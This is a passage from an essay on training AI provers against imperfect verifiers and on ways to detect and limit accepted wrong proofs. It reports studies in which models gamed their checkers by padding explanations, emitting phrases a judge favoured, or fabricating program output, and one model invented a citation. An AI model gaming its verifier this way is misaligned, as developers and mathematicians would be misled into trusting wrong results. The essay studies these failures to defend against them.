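Correct answers more than double at first, because training removes rejected answers faster than it lowers the correct share of accepted ones. A developer who measured true accuracy only during this phase would conclude that training was working. Later, few rejected answers remain, and the accepted wrong answer becomes more common at the expense of the correct one. If training continued indefinitely, the wrong answer would take over completely. If the starting figures were 15% correct and 10% wrong but accepted, the correct answer would take over instead.

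A lower threshold can move a model across this dividing line. Take the two verifiers from the earlier retry example and suppose that 15% of a prover's arguments are correct. Wrong arguments would make up about 32% of what the strict verifier accepts and about 56% of what the lenient one accepts. (The strict verifier also rejects some correct arguments, but the condition still holds if those count as part of N.)

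The dividing line is at one half only in this simple case. It drops to one fifth if the model splits its correct answers equally among four texts, each with its own parameter, while the accepted wrong answers are all the same text. Training strengthens each text according to how often the model writes it, so a single repeated wrong answer can outgrow correct answers that vary.

Real models also share parameters between answers, so leakage matters. Suppose training can change only how polished an answer is, and polish is 0 for rejected answers, 1 for correct ones and 2 for accepted wrong ones. Both differences in the leakage term are then 1, and the condition becomes 1 + q > 0, which always holds. The wrong share would grow from any starting level, because the increase in polish that moves the model from rejected answers to correct ones also moves it from correct answers to accepted wrong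 ones. If correct answers instead had a polish of 2 and accepted wrong ones had 1, the condition would be −2 + q > 0, and the wrong share would always shrink.

The condition describes a single moment, so the share that is wrong can grow for a while and then shrink. Moya and colleagues also tested their analysis on a language model and found that the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell.

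### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot notice the problem from the records of a training run if those records contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's own verdicts. This holds even if the developer keeps everything else, including the questions, the answers, the model's parameters and every update.

Two worlds could have the same model and the same verifier, giving the same verdicts, even though every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it produces the same records with the same probabilities in both worlds. An alarm based on those records must go off equally often in both, so it can't show whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers.

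Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help the developer identify them. For any accepted answer, the records would look the same whether it was correct or wrong. Any method the developer uses to label the answer from those records will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

The developer also can't safely correct the training by using the records alone. If an adjustment makes accepted wrong answers less likely without making correct ones less likely, the same adjustment would make correct answers less likely in a world where the two groups have swapped places. Common safeguards, such as limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, have the same problem. They may still help in practice, but they can't guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without also reducing correct ones.

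These proofs allow any set of accepted answers to be the wrong ones, however absurd that would be mathematically. A mathematician who reads an accepted proof and finds that 177 is 3 × 59 can rule out most of those possibilities, using knowledge that the verifier's verdict didn't contain. The result is therefore a reason to check some accepted answers independently, not to think that the errors are undetectable. But a rising acceptance rate, however carefully recorded, doesn't show whether the prover has improved or the verifier is being exploited more effectively.

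### Random errors do limited harm

Experiments have given different results on how much a faulty verifier damages training. Some of the more reassuring results are in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small language model, to write short Python programs, and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. They then repeated the training with deliberate errors in the test results. At an error rate of 20%, for example, they reversed every test result for one in five groups of answers, choosing the groups afresh each time.

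Without errors, the trained model scored 89.0% on 90 problems it had not trained on. At every tested error rate up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of that, and a 30% rate lowered it by about 2 points. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially. The 95% interval for the effect of a 20% rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the uncertainty is larger than the measured difference at that rate.

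The model can still learn despite such errors because they mostly cancel out. Reversing all the verdicts in a group reverses that group's update. If this happens to one group in five, the other four still outweigh it, and the average update keeps 60% of its strength. Errors on individual answers within a group can do more harm because they distort the comparison between answers. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%.

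Random false acceptances and random false rejections may not be equally harmful, and experiments disagree about which are worse. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues added random errors of each kind while training on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and found the false rejections more damaging, which seems to support lenient checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment on programming problems by Rad and colleagues with the opposite result. With the same overall loss of signal, training ended with a score of 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

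The difficulty of the problems could explain the difference. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct. A false rejection rate of 20% then affects 16% of all answers, while a false acceptance rate of 20% affects only 4%. The correlation between reward and correctness falls to 0.67 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. If only 20% are correct, the figures for the two cases swap. GSM8K is easy for most current models, whereas the scores in the programming experiment suggest that most answers there were wrong. Research-level proofs are more like the programming problems, so even random false acceptances would probably do more harm there than false rejections.

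### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers usually make mistakes on particular kinds of answer rather than at random, and a model can learn to produce more or fewer of those answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two types of error. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can check every answer, and then added specific faults to the checker. With an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20% of sums correct to about 90%.

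Random errors again mostly slowed training, as did false rejections with a consistent pattern. In one test, the checker rejected any correct answer that used a common piece of mathematical formatting. The models learned to avoid the formatting and then improved almost as much as usual. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while another model, OLMo, learned to repeat English words in a way that got past the language detector. Both models still got better at arithmetic.

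Consistent false acceptances did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about the 50th of 500 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the models had almost nothing to learn from and their accuracy stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

They also had the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and otherwise reasoned much as before, but its accuracy did not reach the usual level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write a program and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it wrote code and reported −33.054.

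Whether rewarding a phrase leads to collapse or a plateau depends on what else changes when the model adopts it. Egashira and colleagues measured how often answers containing a given phrase appeared at the start of training, and whether those answers were more accurate than the model's other answers to the same question. Rewarding a common phrase tended to cause collapse if the answers containing it were mostly less accurate, and a plateau if they were mostly more accurate. A rare phrase from less accurate answers usually disappeared before the model could exploit it.

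The checker's error rate at the start was a poor predictor of how well the models turned out. In another test, Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted nearby answers so that it accepted them on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that it accepted, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because training now pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

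#### Padding an explanation

Arithmetic answers contain little reasoning for a checker to misjudge. Arunkumar and colleagues studied a task in which the verifier grades a model's explanation of why a computer system allowed or blocked a request. The model had to cite some of the request's ten features. The system's rules were simple enough for a program to work out exactly which features mattered, so the researchers could calculate every explanation's true score.

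In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters was trained against several faulty verifiers. One of them checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalise irrelevant ones. Before this training, the model's explanations had an average true score of 0.731. Training with the exact score raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Training with the faulty verifier lowered it to 0.667 and 0.639, although the verifier's own score in the first run was 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one example citing eight features when only three mattered.

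A second verifier, which checked for missing features but not for superfluous ones, had a similar effect. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier "optimistic" if it scores explanations above their true score on average, and "pessimistic" if it scores them below. In their main set of runs, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones with the same amount of misranking. They recommend erring on the pessimistic side when a choice between the two is unavoidable.

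Pessimistic verifiers also did harm. One made random mistakes about which features an explanation had cited. With a 15% chance of error per feature, the true score ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, about as low as with the padded explanations. Because there were ten features, the verifier misread at least one in roughly four explanations out of five. The model did not learn to exploit these mistakes, but it learned much less than it would have from the exact score.

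The size of the loss also varied between setups. With different software, and in some runs a different model, training with the verifier that overlooked padding still left the model worse off than exact training in all 10 comparisons. However, the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and only 7 of the 10 were clearly larger than chance. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for this gap, but none accounted for it. Their result supports the claim that leniency about padding leads to padding, but it can't be used to predict how much harm that leniency would do in a different task.

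#### Model judges as the source of reward

The errors in these experiments were mostly artificial, but training against ordinary model judges has failed in similar ways. Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores given by the judge kept rising. They ran each judge only once and did not establish how the model was getting higher scores from the smaller judge.

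Gupta and Joshi describe starker cases, including judges that accept answers containing only a stock opening. In one experiment with such a judge, more than 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, training on competition mathematics collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and the model mostly submitted empty answers. Anyone who looked at these outputs would see that something was wrong, but it would be harder to notice that a judge had overlooked a subtle gap in a proof.

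A judge can also become less reliable as the prover improves. The survey cites one study, outside training, in which the same judge, working without reference answers, accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's.

Persistent errors do not always cause trouble. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks using either the original tests, some of which accept wrong programs, or corrected ones. The faults had not been planted and stayed the same throughout training. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and that the model did not exploit the faults more as training went on.

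### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how common the error is, and this accounts for most of the disagreement. Random errors are unrelated to the content of an answer, so the model can't learn to cause them, and the mistaken rewards largely cancel over many examples. Plesner and colleagues found this for errors of up to 20%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues were also studying random errors when they found false rejections more harmful than false acceptances. Neither result is much evidence about a verifier that a prover can learn to fool.

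If a verifier consistently rejects one kind of correct answer, the model gets more reward by learning to give correct answers of another kind. But if the verifier consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to give those and get full reward without being correct. Egashira and colleagues found that the first error delayed training, while the second made it plateau or collapse.

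The faulty program tests were also consistent, yet they did little harm. Each accepted different wrong programs for its own task, so there may have been no single habit that would raise scores across many tasks, whereas padding and a stock opening that a judge likes raise scores everywhere. A small model may also be too weak to find an error that a stronger one would exploit, so a lack of harm in a small model is only limited reassurance about stronger ones.

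### Training with a lenient standard for unfamiliar proofs

If a verifier lowers its threshold for unfamiliar-looking proofs, a prover can exploit this on every theorem with the same change of style, which it controls completely. In the experiments, false acceptances did the most damage when the verifier's errors were consistent and the prover could trigger them.

The outcome would depend partly on how the prover already uses unfamiliar methods. If it seldom writes unfamiliar-looking proofs and they are usually wrong, the results for rare phrases suggest that the habit could die out before it spread. The risk would be greater if the prover already wrote many such proofs, because training could reinforce them at the expense of its sound ones. This is an extrapolation from arithmetic, since none of the experiments described here trained a model to write proofs. Style is also much harder to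 separate from the mathematics in a proof than the word "Certainly" is from a sum.

An overly strict verifier can also harm training in a way that is easy to miss. If it always rejects unfamiliar methods, the prover learns to avoid them, just as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected English. Most theorems in training probably have a conventional proof, so the prover's success rate could recover fully and the developer would see only a delay. But the prover would have stopped trying the methods that the verifier couldn't follow. It would then do worse on theorems that need those methods, and training on such theorems wouldn't help, because the verifier would reject every correct proof.

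## Ways to hear unusual arguments without accepting more wrong ones

Some remedies for the rejection of unfamiliar proofs make a verifier better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, while others only lower its threshold for accepting a proof. Two good test cases are Furstenberg's proof, as it looks to a checker who knows no topology, and the last-digit proof, disguised as an argument about "generated" digits.

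### Checking one objection at a time

Checking an objection that someone else has raised is often easier than finding an error in a long argument. Nie and colleagues based their method, OSVerify (October 2026), on this difference. One model, the proposer, reads the whole solution and lists specific errors, then rereads each half and each quarter with the full text still in view. For each suspected error, it must quote the passage, state what is wrong and explain how this defeats the conclusion. A second model, the validator, considers each objection separately and votes 16 times on whether it is unreal, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the solution if any objection gets enough "substantial" votes.

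The table compares OSVerify with 16 ordinary votes on the whole solution. Both used gpt-oss-120b, with thresholds that rejected at most 5% of correct solutions. Hard2Verify contains AI solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains human and AI solutions to the 20 problems from the first two rounds of First Proof.

| Wrong solutions rejected | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
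|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

This is better discrimination, because every column has the same limit on false rejections. By the earlier formulas, d′ on Putnam100 rises from about 1.35 with voting to 2.2 with OSVerify. If 2% of candidates are correct, an expert would do about 33 reviews for each correct solution kept with voting, about 16 with OSVerify, and about 6 with the trained validator.

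The 70.4% figure is uncertain because it varied with a standard deviation of 14 points when Nie and colleagues redrew the votes, and because they had chosen the threshold on the same solutions. But in the earlier test, where the threshold was set on other solutions and voting rejected nothing under the 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's advantage. When each method used about 128,000 tokens per solution, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the wrong Putnam solutions and voting rejected 41.4%.

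One Hard2Verify solution shows how much a specific objection can help. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and the solution claims that every cut must run all the way across. Take a square whose top half is one rectangle, and let a vertical cut divide the bottom half in two. The cut stops in the middle of the square, at a point that is a corner of only two rectangles, so the condition holds and the claim is false. This counterexample takes about a minute to check, but the experts who marked the solution step by step had accepted the claim. Nie and colleagues found the error when they re-examined the labels.

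The validator's instructions should help correct but unfamiliar proofs. An objection has to be mathematically correct, a counterexample has to satisfy every assumption in the proof, and a missing explanation doesn't count as proof that a step is false, so not knowing a method is no reason to reject it. A checker who asks why the union in Furstenberg's proof is closed has found an omission, which the validator can call minor if a competent reader could fill it in.

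However, nobody has tested this on correct proofs chosen for being unfamiliar. The correct solutions in Putnam100 are official ones, and the untrained validator still sometimes made the same mistake every time. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, OSVerify could not reject any wrong solutions, so all 16 votes must have confirmed a supposed error in at least one official solution. A long, strange proof is also likely to attract more objections. If each mistaken objection has a 1% chance of succeeding, a correct proof that draws five of them has about a 5% chance of being rejected, and one that draws twenty has about an 18% chance.

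OSVerify passes any solution in which it can't confirm an error. This is sensible when an expert reads whatever passes, but as a final verdict it would favour a prover whose framework is too obscure for anyone to raise an objection. The instructions for FirstProof-Eval add to this risk by treating a gap as minor, even when the missing lemma is difficult, if the solution gives a coherent route and nobody has shown that the route fails. This is the riskiest kind of leniency because it lets a prover omit the step it can't prove.

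Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions survived revision. A verifier that rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have rejected all of them. A list of objections was more useful here than a verdict because an author can repair a specific fault. The list saves experts less time if it includes many mistaken objections, and the 11 successes don't show how common those are.

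### Taking a doubtful lemma out of its proof

OSVerify always keeps the whole solution in view. Dang and colleagues instead test claims separately from the drafts they came from, because they think a plausible proof can contaminate the grader's judgement and trap the system in a cognitive well. When their pipeline gets stuck, a model picks out the unproved claims that the best drafts depend on and writes each claim and its negation as separate problems. Fresh copies of the model, which have not seen the drafts, try to prove both. If exactly one attempt earns full marks, the pipeline records that side as proved and passes it to the next round of solvers. Otherwise the claim remains unresolved.

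This should work well on both test cases. The claim in the last-digit proof is that every number ending in 7 has a prime factor ending in 7. A solver can prove the negation with one example, 27, whose only prime factor is 3. Extraction also removes the claim's disguise. A solver that hasn't seen the proof won't know what "7 is generated" means, so the extracted problem has to include the definition, which contains the false claim in ordinary terms. For Furstenberg's proof, the extracted problem would be to show that a finite union of closed sets is closed in his sense. A solver can do this from the definition without having studied topology.

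To measure the benefit of the lemma tests, Dang and colleagues removed them and let the ordinary cycle of grading and revision use as many tokens as the full pipeline had needed on its hardest problem. On their 30 olympiad-style problems, the reduced version scored 34.3% and the full pipeline 55%, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap is probably not chance, since ten repeated runs with another Gemini model imply a standard deviation of only about 5 points between runs. But the scores measure problem solving, so they don't show how often the lemma tests expose a wrong proof or keep an unfamiliar one from being rejected.

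Removing the context can also create errors. A lemma may depend on an assumption made several pages earlier. If the extraction omits that assumption, a fresh solver may correctly disprove something the proof never claimed. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. For a theory like Mochizuki's, there may be no practical way to isolate a lemma, because its definitions would depend on hundreds of pages of other material.

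### Making every step stand on its own

The strict step-by-step judge that Sun published in June 2026 mainly raises the threshold for acceptance by rejecting any proof with a step it can't verify. It also keeps separate records of what the proof has established, which outside theorems the proof uses and what counts as routine background. For each outside theorem, the judge must state the exact version the proof needs and either prove it or cite a precise source. This rule should expose invented citations, such as the theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed to a paper that doesn't contain it. The judge also may not repair a step by replacing it with a different argument.

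According to Sun, the two invalid proofs that fooled an ordinary judge used a rigorous-looking form to present false claims about mathematics that the model didn't know well. This fits the worry about unfamiliarity, but two proofs are too few to establish a pattern. The strict judge rejected ten out of ten, but even that result is compatible with a false acceptance rate as high as about 26%.

Two of the three valid proofs that the strict judge failed to verify were for the same problem and divided by the diagonal entries of a certain matrix. Specialists assume that those entries are positive, but the condition stated in the problem allows zeros. The third was the proof that relied on a group being linear. The judge verified it when Sun also provided a reference solution and the problem's conditions. A correct argument may therefore need only an added sentence about its conventions to pass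 at the same threshold, but the prover has no chance to add it if the judge never questions the prover.

It is unclear how much the records contribute. A simpler judge that read one sentence at a time without the records classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the strict judge, but accepted one more wrong proof and one more correct proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when Sun only asked it to find flaws or gaps, although he suspects that its training data included discussions of these problems.

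A less severe approach is to reorganise the proof before checking it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. A model then checks each block, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct. Finally, another call to the model decides which reported errors matter under a standard that the user can set.

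One example is a wrong solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. An early lemma shows that a set can't contain both a number d and its opposite −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader who remembers the early lemma only roughly might miss the change, but a block that lists its premises puts the two statements side by side.

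On Hard2Verify, checking a solution in blocks and asking a judge to read the whole solution both caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but checking in blocks raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, checking in blocks caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms, so it was better at telling errors from correct reasoning.

Blocks help with an unfamiliar proof because each step comes with the definitions it needs. But a model that rewrites the proof into blocks without understanding the method may add an error or silently repair one. Barkallah and colleagues try to limit this by having a model compare the rewritten version with the original. The method can also be combined with OSVerify's validator, which tests the block checker's objections one at a time. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections on Hard2Verify, this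 combination rejected 92.6% of wrong solutions, while voting on the block checker's verdicts rejected none.

### What a formal proof leaves to the reader

A program that checks formal proofs applies the same rules whether or not the method is familiar. It checks Furstenberg's topological proof that there are infinitely many primes the same way it checks Euclid's, and fluent writing doesn't help a wrong step pass. But the program checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement means what the author says it means.

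One wrong connective is enough to spoil it. Suppose a prover formalises "infinitely many primes end in 7" as follows:

> For every n there is a number p greater than n such that, if p is prime, then p ends in 7.

This statement is trivial to prove, though it looks reasonable, because the condition holds automatically for any p above n that isn't prime. It should have said that p is prime *and* ends in 7. Lean would still accept a proof of the faulty version, because the proof itself would be correct.

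A reader can often catch such a mistake by changing the statement in a way that should make it false. Replacing 7 with 4 should do this, since no prime ends in 4, but the faulty statement can still be proved. Another precaution is to have someone other than the prover write the formal statement before the prover starts work, because a prover that can choose its own statement is under selection pressure to find one that is easy to prove.

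A theorem's statement is usually much easier to read than its proof. If the theorem concerns ordinary numbers, a reader can ignore every strange definition that appears only in the proof. Formal proof is therefore especially useful when someone applies unfamiliar methods to a familiar question, as in a new proof of the abc conjecture. It helps less when the theorem is about newly invented objects, because the reader then has to understand their definitions to know what has been proved.

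The main obstacle is how much work formalisation takes. Barkallah and colleagues note that the libraries of formal definitions needed for modern research are far from complete, and that formalising a piece of research can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. The 17 million lines of Lean behind the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis suggest that laboratories with the strongest systems can now do this much work. But an outsider with a new method may have to build a library before formalising the first lemma.

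Partial formalisation is a compromise in which the prover states the main results of the new theory as assumptions and formalises only the deduction of the theorem from them. Heegner's readers doubted one claim that he took from Weber. If he could have given them a formal proof with that claim as its only assumption, they would have known that only that claim needed checking.

However, a partial formalisation is only as good as the checking of its assumptions. The last-digit proof passes any formal checker if the prover may assume its false step. Because 27 is a counterexample, that assumption contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and a prover can derive any theorem from it. A partial formalisation still helps if it reduces hundreds of pages to a few claims that people can test separately. If it leaves the hardest parts as black boxes, as Project LANA found in the code from Mochizuki's group,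 readers still have to check those parts themselves.

### Auditing what the verifier has accepted

None of these methods removes every false acceptance, and a prover in training can learn to exploit the ones that remain. The training record can't show which accepted answers are wrong, so Moya and colleagues have someone who knows the truth label a sample of accepted answers as correct or wrong.

Simply training the model away from the audited errors could also make correct answers rarer, since the two may share features. Moya and colleagues therefore adjust the correction. Let g be the direction in which the parameters should move to raise the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that does the same for the audited wrong answers (both are gradients). The correction is

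u = −λ [h − (h·g / g·g) g]

where λ sets its strength. Subtracting the part of h that lies along g leaves a change at right angles to g, so the correction doesn't alter how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so whatever the wrong ones lose, the correct ones gain.

Suppose the audits cover the wrong answer in the earlier three-answer example, which starts with 10% correct answers and 15% accepted wrong ones. The correction then raises the correct answer's parameter at a rate of 0.063λ and lowers the wrong answer's at 0.055λ. The wrong share of accepted answers falls if λ exceeds about 0.3, but the wrong answer becomes less common only if λ exceeds about 4.8. When λ is between these values, that share falls even though the model makes more accepted errors than before.

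Moya and colleagues tested audits of accepted answers on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct, close to the 97.2% with audits of all of them.

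A program can easily audit digits, but auditing a proof takes an expert. Nie and colleagues trained their validator on about 100,000 sampled outputs. If a prover were trained on that many proofs and the verifier accepted half of them, experts would have to read more than 12,000 proofs to audit a quarter of those accepted. Experts also miss errors, but the theory assumes that the labels are right.

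The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so it offers no remedy when a prover has stopped using unfamiliar methods because the verifier always rejects them. Audits of accepted proofs would miss these cases, so developers would also have to audit some rejected proofs, particularly unfamiliar ones, and reward those that turn out to be correct.

Even a small audit can estimate how many of the unfamiliar-looking proofs that passed are wrong, though it can't correct the problem. If experts check 50 of these proofs at random and find no errors, probably fewer than 6% are wrong. If they find many more errors than in familiar-looking proofs that passed, the verifier's threshold for unfamiliar arguments is too low.

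### Keeping an argument without accepting it

When a verifier can neither confirm nor refute an argument, it could keep the argument on record instead of accepting or rejecting it, let others cite it as unproved, and require the prover to explain the disputed steps. Mathematicians debated a similar arrangement in the 1990s.

In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried about important results that people announced with intuitive arguments and never fully proved. Such a claim can slow work on a subject, because whoever later supplies the proof gets little credit for a result already attributed to someone else. Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation but wanted authors to label it, for example by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem". They also wanted a large share of the credit to go to the person who completes the proof.

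One of their examples was William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. He had earlier proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but had explained little of the background others needed, and people soon left the field. He tried harder to teach others how he thought when he worked on three-dimensional spaces. He also argued that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about its ideas, not because they check formal arguments.

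The label that Jaffe and Quinn proposed suits an unusual argument from an AI system, because for now it avoids both accepting a wrong argument and rejecting a correct one. Heegner's proof would have stayed under consideration without anybody having to vouch for it. But Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that hundreds of unread manuscripts marked "unproved" might discourage specialists from working on those problems without helping anyone understand them.

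Developers should also not reward a prover during training for getting arguments onto the provisional list. Doing so would turn the list into a verifier with a very low threshold, and training would select for arguments that pass it. Jaffe and Quinn's rule about credit does something similar for human authors.

Later results that depend on a provisional theorem must also be labeled provisional. If each provisional theorem independently has a 90% chance of being right, the five theorems behind a result have only a 59% chance of all being right. Sun's judge already does similar labeling within a single proof, where it marks any reasoning that depends on an unconfirmed theorem as conditional.

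#### Questions that the prover has to answer

An answer about a disputed step is useful only if it leads to something the verifier can check. In the protocol that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a person asks a language model for details and tests them one at a time. Each passed test adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if any test fails or the rounds run out. A reply that only clarifies the argument can guide the next question but adds no evidence. This rule guards against the effect of plausible explanations that Cai and colleagues found.

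More questions reduce false acceptances but give a correct argument more chances to fail. Suppose a wrong argument passes each test at most half the time, regardless of the earlier results. It then passes five tests no more than about 3% of the time. A correct argument passes a test only if the prover answers properly and the reader checks the answer properly. If both happen 95% of the time, the argument passes all five tests 77% of the time. With an unfamiliar method, the reader's mistakes might lower the pass rate to 80% per test, and the argument would then pass all five only 33% of the time. An argument that fails this way should probably stay provisional, since the reader may have made the mistake.

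The assumption that each test catches half of wrong arguments is generous for proofs. If only one step in a 100-step proof is wrong, checking a random step finds it 1% of the time. Reducing the false acceptance rate to 5% would take almost 300 such checks, which is more work than reading every step once. Readers would do better to check the steps that look weakest, but then they have no guarantee of how often they will catch an error that the prover has hidden well. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only with language models on both sides. For some pairs of models, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not.

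### Who should pay for the checking

Referees have traditionally left much of the responsibility for correctness to the author. In *AI in math*, Vels (2026) reports mathematician Jim Portegies's view that this let reviewers concentrate on the quality and importance of the work. Manuscripts written with AI need much closer reading, and he thinks it remains to be seen whether reviewers will do it.

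According to Vels, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, whose signatories include Terence Tao, calls on researchers to disclose when and how they used AI, cite sources carefully and make sure that a human is ultimately responsible for the result. It also calls for stricter guidelines at universities, journals and funders, but not for a ban. If researchers disclose their AI use, referees know to check the steps that a human author would be unlikely to get wrong. Making a human responsible adds protection only if that person understands the proof well enough to answer questions about it.

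Nie and colleagues cite a warning from the mathematician Henry Cohn that people who produce AI solutions without verifying them can shift a great deal of work onto the research community. There is a good case for making the owner of an AI prover responsible for that work instead. The owner decides how many arguments to submit, can run a method such as OSVerify first, and is the only one who knows how many earlier attempts failed. If the owner also had to pay for expert reviews, it would have a reason to filter its submissions. If an accepted proof is worth 20 times the cost of a review, submitting is profitable only when the chance of acceptance is above 5%.

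A fee of this kind discourages hopeless arguments but not persuasive wrong ones, which have a good chance of acceptance. Deterring those requires a penalty that applies if somebody later finds the error, like the negative marks in the third round of First Proof. The owner could also contribute work, by stating every convention, rewriting the proof in separate blocks or formalising whichever step the referees dispute. For a company with a powerful model, this work may cost much less than a week of an expert's time.

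The same demands would have shut out Heegner, who had no institution behind him. A small free allowance for each person would protect authors like him, because the volume of submissions is what overwhelms reviewers, and an outsider with one proof adds very little to it. But an allowance works only if a prover can't claim it repeatedly under different names, so journals would need to know who is submitting, even if they hide the name from the referees.
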